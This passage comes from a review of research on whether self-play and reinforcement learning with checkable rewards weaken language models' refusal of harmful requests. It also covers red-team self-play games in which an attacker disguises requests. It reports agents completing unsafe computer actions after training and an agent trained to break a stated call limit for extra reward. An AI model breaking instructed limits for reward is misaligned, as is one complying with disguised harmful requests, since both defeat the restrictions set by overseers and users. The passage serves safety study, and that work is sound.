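A bigger problem with the table is the choice of starting models. All four are base models with no refusal training. Before self-play, they already gave harmful replies to 18% to 45% of the requests, depending on the model and the test. A critic can fairly say that this experiment tests how self-play affects models without safety training, which are not the kind companies release to the public.

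Even base models sometimes refuse requests. The coding models refused almost a third of the requests in RedCode-Gen, and nearly all of those refusals disappeared after self-play. So self-play can remove a habit of refusing, but this habit was weak to begin with, and a deliberately trained one might last longer.

Another weakness of the safe rates is that they can fall when a model becomes more competent. HEx-PHI is especially prone to this because its judge gives a 4 to a reply that contains prohibited material but doesn't directly do what the user asked, and a 5 to one that fully carries out the request. Only a 5 counts as unsafe, so the safe rate of a model that was always willing to help could fall just because its answers became more complete.

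The 14B coding model gained the most in coding and mathematics, 13.2 points overall, but its safe rate on SALAD-Bench fell the least. This suggests that greater competence doesn't fully explain why the models look less safe. It also counts against a simple trade of safety for reasoning ability, though four models are too few to rule out either explanation. All four models had plenty of room to improve their safe rates, but the rates fell, which random drift would not predict.

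Competence can't explain the RedCode-Gen results in the same way, because that column counts refusals. The judge, GPT-4o, scores a reply 0 only if it clearly declines and contains no code. Irrelevant or completely wrong code gets at least a 1, so it doesn't count as a refusal. The coding models did become much less likely to decline, but the table doesn't show whether the code they wrote instead would have worked as malware.

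RedCode-Gen is also the test that most resembles the training, because it describes a function and asks the model to write it. In Absolute Zero, the model spends much of its time writing Python functions, and a proposal that doesn't contain a valid program receives −1, the lowest possible reward. A model that declined to write code during training would receive this penalty. Absolute Zero may therefore teach a model always to answer a request for code with code, and the model may do the same when asked for malware. This mechanism is more specific than a general erosion of safety, and it would explain why refusals collapsed on RedCode-Gen while the general safe rates fell by less than 12 points.

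The falls on the other tests show that the change isn't confined to code. It also doesn't depend on the format of the training prompts. Zhao and colleagues used a template that tells the model to think before it answers, and Shao and colleagues used Qwen's standard chat format, with an opening instruction to be a helpful assistant.

### Two agents that had already had further training

Shao and colleagues tested two other systems to which the base-model objection only partly applies. One of them, AgentGen, uses language models to write simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on records of how to complete them. The version they tested began as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model far larger than the others. After training, its safe rate fell on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 cases in which an agent could do something unsafe with its tools. The paper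 shows the fall only in a chart, so its exact size is uncertain. AgentGen is also further from self-play than Absolute Zero, because its agent doesn't earn rewards on problems it set for itself.

SEAgent is closer. It learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks from a "curriculum generator", which makes them harder as the agent improves. It began as UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a model that developers had already trained for computer use. Shao and colleagues put it through 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety test for such agents, and counted how often it completed an unsafe action. The total rose from 39.5% to 55.3%:

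| Type of case | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Web | 54.5 | 68.2 |
| Multimedia | 60.0 | 91.7 |
| Office | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| Code | 68.2 | 77.3 |
| Social media | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phishing emails | 55.6 | 72.7 |
| reCAPTCHA (tests for telling people from bots) | 44.4 | 12.5 |
| Accounts | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| Phishing websites | 18.2 | 71.4 |

Eight types of case got worse, one stayed the same and one improved. Each row represents only a handful of cases, so the large improvement on reCAPTCHA and the large decline on phishing websites may mean little.

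The totals are also hard to reconstruct. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 140, so the test must have left out some cases or weighted them unequally. The first total matches the plain average of the ten rows, but the same average after training is 53.3%, not the reported 55.3%. With either figure, the rate of unsafe actions rose by roughly 14 to 16 percentage points.

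A more capable agent will complete more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones, and SEAgent had become much more capable. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 11.8% to 35.3% in VLC, a media player, and from 23.1% to 42.3% in GIMP, an image editor. This improvement could account for much of the increase in the multimedia row, but it explains the phishing row less well, since clicking a link takes little skill. Shao and colleagues report that the original agent avoided phishing sites and the trained one no longer did.

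Shao and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent *intended* to do something unsafe, whether or not it succeeded. This measure is less sensitive to skill, and it also got worse for most types of case, though the paper gives the results only in a chart. The transcripts are consistent with this result. In one, a user wants to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media, and the trained agent opens GIMP and starts adding the caption. The researchers report that the original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions and that self-training removed this ability.

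SEAgent is therefore better evidence that self-training weakens refusal than its headline figure suggests. But it is one small agent, and the paper omits the figures that bear most directly on its willingness to comply with harmful requests.

### Models that refused almost everything

Liu, Fu and Ho answer the base-model objection by starting from models that already refuse nearly every harmful request. They chose three small instruction-tuned models because these are closer to what people deploy, and trained each for 500 steps with EVOL-RL and, separately, with Absolute Zero. They tracked refusal with the 520 requests in AdvBench, which are blunt enough that a safety-trained model should easily recognise them.

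All the models began with refusal rates between 96% and 99%. They lost 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps, then declined more slowly and finished at around 70% to 75%. The exact figures for EVOL-RL are:

| Model | Before (%) | After 500 steps (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.04 | 69.85 | 29.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.65 | 75.38 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.22 | 72.13 | 24.1 |

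The Qwen model failed to refuse five of the 520 requests before training and more than 150 afterwards. The smallest of the three falls in refusal is more than 11 standard errors, so the choice of requests cannot explain changes this large.

These losses are several times larger than the falls in HarmBench safe rates that Shao and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because the instruction-tuned models refused far more often before self-training, so their refusal rates could fall further. The measures also differ, because a useless reply counts as safe but not as a refusal.

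For the same reason, the new refusal rates don't measure how much harm the models would do. Liu and colleagues write that a model refusing 70% of harmful requests will comply with nearly a third of them, but some of the replies that are not refusals may be useless, especially from a model with 1 billion parameters. The paper takes its evaluation procedure from earlier work and doesn't explain how it recognised a refusal. If the procedure looks for stock phrases near the start of a reply, it could miss refusals by a model that has learned to reason at length before refusing.

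They nevertheless conclude that loss of safety is an "inherent risk" of unconstrained self-evolution, since refusal fell in every combination of three model families and two training methods. This is the best evidence that self-training weakens refusal, and it counters the claim that only base models are affected. But it doesn't establish that the risk is inherent, because the experiment has no comparison group trained for the same 500 steps on human-written problems with known answers. Without one, we can't tell whether self-training is unusually harmful or whether any equally long training on mathematics or coding would reduce refusal as much.

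#### How far to trust the figures

The exact figures are for EVOL-RL, which is less relevant to self-play because it has no proposer and trains on existing problems. Liu and colleagues describe EVOL-RL as learning from self-generated problems, but of the two methods, only Absolute Zero does this. For Absolute Zero, the paper plots the decline in refusal but gives no exact final rates in the text. These curves are the part of the experiment relevant to proposer-solver self-play, and they show a similar fall.

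The main experiments use models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably with the random seed alone, so a single run per combination leaves the size of each drop in refusal uncertain. The direction is more certain, because refusal fell sharply in all six separate runs, which would be very unlikely if training had no consistent effect.

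An appendix adds two experiments but does not specify which training method they used. In one, refusal fell further over a run of 5,000 steps. The other used a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, whose reported score after 500 steps is 69.85%, exactly the figure given for Qwen3-4B in the main text. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

The 69.85% figure is also odd, because no single pass through AdvBench's 520 requests can produce it. Refusing 363 requests would give 69.81%, and refusing 364 would give 70.00%. The two figures for the Llama model have the same problem, while the Gemma-2B figures and the Qwen model's starting score correspond to whole numbers of requests. The scores that don't fit might be averages over several samples, but the paper doesn't mention any averaging. It also once calls the Llama model "Llama-3.2-2B-Instruct", although the model it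 lists has 1 billion parameters.

These slips could not account for the whole fall of 25 points, but they make it unwise to rely on the exact size of the losses or to compare models that differ by only a few points. An independent group could check the central result fairly easily, since the models are small, the training takes only 500 steps, and AdvBench is public. The most useful replication would use Absolute Zero on an instruction-tuned model, repeat the training with several random seeds, and report refusals and harmful replies separately.

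## The case that reinforcement learning with checkable answers leaves safety intact

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that training a model on problems with checkable answers need not make it less safe. They trained their models on mathematics and coding problems written by people, so the work applies to self-play only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for the solver, which in Absolute Zero also samples its own answers and earns a reward when a program marks them correct, but their experiments include no counterpart to the proposer.

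The strongest version of the argument is that a reward for correct answers changes only behavior that affects correctness. If refusing to write hate speech has nothing to do with doing arithmetic correctly, the reward makes such refusals neither more nor less likely. Supervised fine-tuning is riskier because it trains the model to imitate every feature of someone else's text, whether or not that feature helps with the task.

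### Reweighting the paths to an answer

Cho and colleagues treat a reply as the product of two stages. The model first settles on a path, meaning a general pattern of reasoning, and then writes tokens that follow it. Each path *r* has a probability of success *g*(*r*) and a probability of being safe *s*(*r*). Under the usual RLVR objective, which is reward minus β times the KL penalty, the best policy for a prompt *x* gives each path the probability

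$$p^\star(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *p*_ref is the starting model's probability and *Z* makes the total 1. Training multiplies each path's old probability by a weight, *w*(*r*) = e^(*g*(*r*)/β), that grows with its success. The expected change in safety is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

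The covariance is negative if successful paths tend to be unsafe, and zero if safety and success are independent. The theorem gives this ratio as an upper limit on the size of the change, but the proof shows that the size of the change equals the ratio.

Suppose a model has two ways to fix a failing program. The safe path leaves the access controls alone and never works, while the unsafe path switches them off and always does. With β = 1, the weights are e⁰ = 1 and e¹ ≈ 2.72:

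| Path | Probability before | Weight | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, fails | 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 59.5% |
| Unsafe, succeeds | 20% | 2.72 | 0.54 | 40.5% |

Safety falls by 20.5 points, from 80% to 59.5%. Now suppose that the safe and unsafe paths each succeed half the time:

| Path | Probability before | Weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, succeeds | 40% | 2.72 | 58.5% |
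| Safe, fails | 40% | 1 | 21.5% |
| Unsafe, succeeds | 10% | 2.72 | 14.6% |
| Unsafe, fails | 10% | 1 | 5.4% |

The success rate rises from 50% to 73.1%, but the two safe rows still add up to 80%. No reply to a request for a bomb recipe can earn a mathematics reward, so every path has the same weight and the best policy is the one the model already had.

When independence fails, Cho and colleagues show that the change in safety still can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, which measures how far the path probabilities have moved. This limit is correct but loose. In the first example, it is 51 points.

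### Six models trained by reward and two by imitation

Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with their starting models. Six had gone through RLVR. The researchers trained three of these themselves and took the other three from other groups. The other two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, had gone through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data.

Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. BeaverTails, a broad collection of adversarial requests, supplied 1,000 of them. The other four sets contained 178 requests for hate speech, 100 prompts about physical safety, 100 other harmful questions and 40 prompts on divisive topics such as immigration. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). HarmBench's classifier also marked each reply as harmful or not, and the share marked harmful was the attack success rate. The researchers compared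 each trained model's result on a prompt with its starting model's result on the same prompt.

After RLVR, the average harm score changed by −0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.006), and the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, the score rose by 0.83 and the attack success rate by nearly 25 points. The significance test was one-sided, for an increase in harm, so the high p-values for RLVR (0.97 and 1.00) don't prove that nothing changed. The confidence intervals are stronger evidence because they rule out all but a tiny average increase.

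But that average combines very different models. Weighting the five sets by size gives these attack success rates:

| Starting model | Further training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, coding | 14.5 | 15.2 |
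| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

All of the average improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised base model that gave harmful replies to most of the prompts before training. The other four RLVR models got slightly worse, by an average of 2.4 points. They include all three instruction-tuned models, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The largest rise was in the 32B model, whose attack success rate on BeaverTails went from 9.9% to 15.7%, a difference of nearly four standard errors. So "maintains" fairly describes the average, but not every model.

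Even the improvement in the mathematics model may not be a gain in safety. After training with REINFORCE++, its attack success rate on BeaverTails, as judged by HarmBench's classifier, fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, but the other judge's score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76 out of 4. Neither judge counts refusals, and HarmBench's classifier doesn't count vague or very short replies as successful attacks, so the model may just have become less useful to an attacker.

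The last three rows are the best comparison in the study, because all three models were trained from the same starting model. Reinforcement learning added 4 points to the attack success rate, while supervised fine-tuning added 15 and 34. But the supervised models also learned far more. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the starting model scored 13.3%. Reinforcement learning raised that to 16.7%, or one more correct answer, while OpenThinker scored 60.0% and s1.1 scored 53.3%. A model that changes so little can be expected to keep most of its safety training.

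The RLVR models with large gains don't show whether safety alignment survives either, because they started from base models. The ordinary 7B base model, for example, improved from 64.6% to 78.2% on a test of 500 mathematics problems, and its attack success rate rose by only 2.6 points. But it rarely refused harmful requests before RLVR, so it had little refusal behavior to lose.

Cho and colleagues also varied the algorithm, the size of the model (7B or 32B) and the subject (mathematics or coding), and found only small differences in the harm score. Each of these comparisons rests on one or two training runs. Removing the line "Let's think step by step" from the end of their standard test prompt changed the 32B model's harm scores.

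### Learning from fresh samples

Separate research on forgetting supports the argument better than the theorem does. Several groups have found that a model forgets less when it learns from its own current answers, called on-policy data, than when it learns from text from other sources.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained some copies using GRPO without a KL penalty, and others using supervised fine-tuning. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models' scores on those benchmarks fell as they improved at the new task, most sharply when they learned mathematics.

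A small experiment with images suggests why. Researchers trained a network to recognise digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. A network that labels a picture of a 4 as "4" already earns the full reward, so it doesn't have to change. Supervised fine-tuning with arbitrary labels might instead train it to call every 4 an "8". That answer is equally correct but further from the network's original behaviour, and the network becomes worse at recognising clothing.

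Across many training runs, the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting very well in this toy setting (R² = 0.96) and fairly well in language models (R² = 0.71). When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the supervised labels to minimize this divergence, the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from keeping the new model close to the original, which supervised training can also do.

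Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average drop in performance on the others, which included two sets of safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The models trained with supervised learning imitated answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model | Training task | Drop after supervised fine-tuning (points) | Drop after GRPO (points) |
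|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Following instructions | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | General knowledge | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arithmetic | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Training on a model's own text protects it from forgetting only if that text is still typical of what the model writes. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers that the same model had written before training began. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, even more than the 28.9 it lost by imitating the larger model. With GRPO it lost 0.3. When the researchers regenerated the answers at the start of each pass through the data, the models forgot little or nothing.

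Similar evidence comes from work on self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues showed a model a demonstration and had it teach a copy that hadn't seen one. The copy learned from its own attempts, which preserved earlier skills much better than imitating the demonstrations did. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that supervised training on the teacher's answers caused more forgetting than training on the student's own.

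By this account, Absolute Zero should forget little, because its proposer and solver both learn from text the current model has just written. Self-training that reuses a fixed set of old answers should cause more forgetting.

### How training on one prompt affects another

In their theorem, Cho and colleagues derive the best policy for each prompt separately, as if a model had a different set of weights for every question. The training problems include no harmful requests, so a model that solved every problem would get the same score whether it complied with every harmful request or refused them all, and the theorem doesn't determine which it would do.

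In a real network, training on one kind of prompt changes the answers to others, as Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics show. Refusing a mathematics problem never earns a reward, so training makes refusals less likely there, and the change might carry over to harmful requests. But a model that almost never refuses mathematics problems will rarely sample a refusal, so training will have few chances to make refusals less likely.

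Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, tested this weakness in models that handle both images and text. Reinforcement learning on a series of recent, unfamiliar tasks caused severe forgetting of the earlier ones. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn. Their analysis shows that a small divergence on the old prompts would limit forgetting, but GRPO measures divergence on the new ones. Divergence on the new prompts is a good proxy for divergence on the old ones only if the two kinds of prompt are similar enough, and it isn't obvious that Python puzzles are similar enough to harmful requests, such as those for bomb recipes.

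This qualifies the finding in *RL's Razor* that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues also found a looser relationship between the two, with a correlation of 0.52. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows why a shift on one task disrupts another.

Averages can also hide the loss of a single ability. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on navigation puzzles, using GRPO with a KL penalty. Its average over ten other tests rose from 60.9 to 63.7, while its score on an object-counting test fell from 85.7 to 73.5. Chen and colleagues report their safety tests as part of an average over five tasks, so gains on the other tasks could in principle hide a fall in safety. However, Kumar and colleagues found much less forgetting in text-only models, which are closer to those used in self-play.

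### A KL penalty close to zero

The worked example used β = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Cho and colleagues trained their own models with β = 0.0001 at 7B and 0.001 at 32B. A smaller β makes the weights more extreme. In the example where only the unsafe path succeeds, safety after training depends on β like this:

| β | Safety after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% |
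| 0.001 | Effectively zero |

The fallback limit also stops being useful as β approaches zero, because in this example it rises to 200 percentage points, which is too high to rule out any result.

At the settings that Cho and colleagues used, the theorem's KL penalty offers almost no protection, so the guarantee depends entirely on safety and success being independent. If they are, safety stays at 80% however small β becomes. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with no penalty converges to the always-successful policy closest to the starting model. That policy is the starting model restricted to its successful paths. Cho and colleagues' formula approaches the same policy as β shrinks, if each path either always succeeds or always fails. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, too, removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting,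 except when Llama models were trained on following instructions.

Absolute Zero's lack of a KL penalty is therefore less concerning than it first appears. But if independence does not hold, nothing else in the objective limits the damage.

### When breaking a rule pays

Independence is plausible for mathematics, where a correct proof requires no misconduct, but less so for agents, which can often do a job faster by ignoring a restriction. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks of this kind for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. In one, the agent had to complete computing jobs with a limited number of calls to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, and the agent could finish the basic task within it, but extra calls got more work done and earned more reward.

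Training with GRPO taught the agent to break the limit. In one experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict, yet after 128 updates the agent broke the limit for extra reward in 97.9% of its attempts at the service task. The reward was accurate throughout, because the agent really did the extra work. A checkable reward can therefore undermine safety even when the checking is correct, because unsafe paths succeed more often, as in the first worked example.

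The solver in Absolute Zero has to produce only inputs, outputs and short functions, and it gains little by breaking a rule. Rule-breaking is a greater risk in self-play systems that practise on computer use or software engineering. The proposer chooses the tasks in those systems too, and if its reward depends only on difficulty, it has no incentive to avoid tasks that are easiest to solve by breaking a rule.

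### Early stopping and short runs

Cho and colleagues stopped training early, following the recipe they adapted, and their table of settings doesn't list the number of steps. The paper also names one mathematics dataset for training in the text and another in that table. Their 7B instruction-tuned model fell from 91.4% to 90.4% on grade-school problems and from 77.2% to 76.2% on harder ones. The trained model can't be the optimum that the theorem describes. With β at 0.0001, an optimal policy would nearly always solve any training problem that the starting model had even a one-in-a-million chance of solving. Independence predicts the small change in safety, but one would also expect it from a model that training had hardly changed.

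Other results on forgetting also depend on conditions. Chen and colleagues made two passes through the data in their main runs, and in their simulations reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from what the model already did. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot-control models trained on-policy kept their earlier skills only if they were also large and pretrained, and if training was confined to a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA). Absolute Zero doesn't meet that last condition, because it updates the whole model.

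Longer training on a fixed set of problems can also erase what a model learned earlier in the same run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how GRPO works. Once a model always solves a problem, that problem stops producing updates, so nothing maintains the skill as the weights keep changing.

To isolate the effect of training order, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, in their original order or shuffled. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on coding, the success rate on a problem ended an average of 12.4 points below its best when the answers came in order, and only 4.3 points below when they were shuffled. The answers were identical, so the order caused the difference. The study measured reasoning rather than refusal, but refusal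 is in a similar position because the training problems never call for it. Self-play adds another source of drift because the problems change as the proposer learns.

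## The case that self-play can make models safer

Neither of Absolute Zero's rewards depends on whether the model still refuses harmful requests, but several groups have built self-play games whose rewards do. The proposer becomes an attacker that writes requests meant to draw out a harmful reply, and the solver becomes a defender that has to respond safely. On this view, self-play strengthens whatever the game rewards and has no built-in tendency to make a model less safe.

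These systems train on harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, not on mathematics or code. Their results count against the claim that self-play always erodes refusal, but they don't show that refusal survives self-play on Python puzzles. A model could become safer in an attack game and then lose its refusals in a later run of Absolute Zero. Mixing safety training into that run would need to be tested separately.

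### One model as attacker and defender

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built the system that later work usually takes as its baseline. They call it Self-RedTeam, after red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One instruction-tuned model plays both roles with shared weights. It starts from 26,000 seed prompts in WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half of these are harmful, and half resemble harmful requests but are innocent. A round of the game goes like this:

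1. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies to it. Both players reason in a private section that the opponent can't read.
3. A classifier called WildGuard judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
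4. The algorithm updates the shared weights on both players' turns.

In Self-RedTeam, half of the seed prompts skip the attacker's rewriting and go to the defender unchanged, so the defender is also trained on undisguised requests. Self-RedTeam depends more on outside data than Absolute Zero does, because its attacker only rewrites prompts, while Absolute Zero's proposer invents its own tasks.

The main reward has two parts, one for avoiding harm and one for refusing only when appropriate. If each part is worth one point, the scores are:

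| Request, as WildGuard judges it | Defender's reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

The two scores always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum. The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. Both players also earn a small reward for correct formatting, and the attacker earns another if WildGuard still classifies a harmful request as harmful.

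Under that last reward, the attacker loses points for changing a request's meaning if it disguises the request so well that WildGuard classifies it as harmless. With equal weights, the attacker also gains nothing when the disguise fools the defender, as the bottom row shows. The game therefore discourages some of the attacks that a defender most needs to train against.

Self-RedTeam applies a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and training stops after 200 steps. Like Absolute Zero, it normalises rewards separately for each role. Liu and colleagues found this critical when one model learns from opposite rewards.

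### What a Nash equilibrium would guarantee

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches one, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe, as judged by the reward model. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right]$$

where the attacker π_A writes prompt *y*_A, the defender π_D writes reply *y*_D, and *r* is the defender's reward. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0.

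To prove this, suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, so the defender must be scoring −1 or less. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so it would do better by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

In a 2025 talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, co-author Natasha Jaques said the game was "pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model". The theorem supports that cautious wording but not much more:

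- It describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.
- Safety means whatever the reward model accepts. If the reward model mistakes a harmful reply for a safe one, the theorem counts it as safe.
- The attacker must be able to switch to any prompt that would beat the defender. In training, it rewrites only about 6,500 harmful seeds and may never find most of the weak spots.
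- The formatting and faithfulness rewards fall outside the zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues treat them as limits on which strategies the players may use, so the guarantee covers only attacks within those limits.

The proof also treats the defender as always giving the same reply to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. Suppose a prompt gets a helpful reply worth 0.5 with 90% probability and an unsafe reply worth −1 with 10% probability. The defender's average reward is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. If the attacker can hold that average to 0 with other prompts, it does worse by sending this one, so the unsafe reply can persist at equilibrium.

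Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *MAGIC* with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best possible response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every reply the defender might sample is then safe, provided a safe fallback such as refusal always exists. They note that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so their training only approximates it.

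### Self-play compared with defender-only training

Ordinary safety training already rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, so the useful question is what the attacker adds. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with defender-only training, in which the model practises the defender's role on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions below include supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 of the starting model's own replies to ordinary prompts. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after defender-only training and after self-play:

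| Model (instruction-tuned) | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Suspicious-looking but harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9 | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8 | 99.2 / 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9 | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1 | 99.2 / 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4 | 99.2 / 98.8 / 96.9 |
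| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4 | 98.4 / 94.1 / 93.6 |

Both methods made every model safer. Self-play did better against WildJailbreak's disguised attacks, by 4.5 to 13.3 points, but this test is the most like the training, because the seeds came from other parts of the same dataset. On HarmBench's attacks, self-play was ahead for two models and slightly behind for the other two. The self-play models also refused a few more harmless requests.

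The comparison doesn't show that the attacker has to keep learning. Liu and colleagues report rewriting prompts only for the runs with an attacker, so the defender-only models apparently practised on plain requests. A defender trained on disguised requests from a fixed attacker might have done as well as one trained against an attacker that adapts. Self-play does seem to produce more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, while under self-play no tactic made up more than 30%.

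Self-play can restore refusal in a model that has almost none. A version of Llama whose refusals had been removed gave safe responses to 1.4% of a set of plainly toxic requests before self-play and 84.6% after. Defender-only training did slightly better on this test, at 87.3%, so most of the improvement comes from the safety reward. Self-play again did better on WildJailbreak's disguised attacks, where 24.0% succeeded, compared with 43.2% after defender-only training.

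#### General ability

Without the supervised fine-tuning, the 14B model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play and to 22.5% after defender-only training. Both drops probably happened because the reward measures harm and refusal but not answer quality. With the fine-tuning, the win rate was 38.1% after self-play and 35.5% after defender-only training. The fine-tuning also reduced safety somewhat. Without it, self-play had beaten defender-only training on HarmBench's attacks for all four models.

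The 14B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 78.9% after self-play on safety. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow instructions about things like length and format, fell from 80.4% to 74.3%, about the same as after defender-only training.

#### How safe the defenders became

Liu and colleagues' main claim is that self-play reduces attack success by up to 95%. This matches Llama's result on a set of undisguised harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Harder attacks still often worked. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that spreads a request over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 76% of harmful tasks against the original 14B model and 66% after self-play, a difference of five tasks out of 50.

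The defenders also improved under judges other than WildGuard, which is evidence that they did not merely learn to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer. PAIR, a different automated attack, uses HarmBench's classifier as its judge, and its success rate against the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The three Qwen models also improved against X-Teaming, with GPT-4o as judge.

### An attacker that refuses to attack

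Training one role can change how the model behaves in the other. Liu and colleagues sampled attacks from partway through training onwards, and Llama's attacker had refused to write 1,144 of 4,527 (25.27%), while the Qwen attackers refused at most 0.11%. They describe Llama's refusals as safety alignment "leaking" into the attacker role through the shared weights, and note that Llama already tends to refuse too much.

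Llama may simply have kept its original habit of refusing. Wen and colleagues found that, before self-play training, an instruction-tuned model such as Llama 3.1 8B often refuses when asked to rewrite harmful requests, so they had to fine-tune their attacker on examples before starting self-play.

The Llama model that almost never refused before self-play is a better test of leakage. After self-play, its attacker refused 7.21% of the time. It probably learned to refuse from the defender's training, even though refusing wastes the attacker's turn. Liu and colleagues interpret the fall from 25.27% to 7.21% as a sign that training reduces the problem, but those figures come from different starting models.

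If so, a habit learned in one role spread through the shared weights to a role whose reward opposed it. Absolute Zero's roles also share weights, and the model uses those same weights when it responds to ordinary users. The spillover in Self-RedTeam made the model refuse more, but in Absolute Zero a learned habit of always producing code could spread in the same way and make the model refuse less.

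### Two objections to the equilibrium argument

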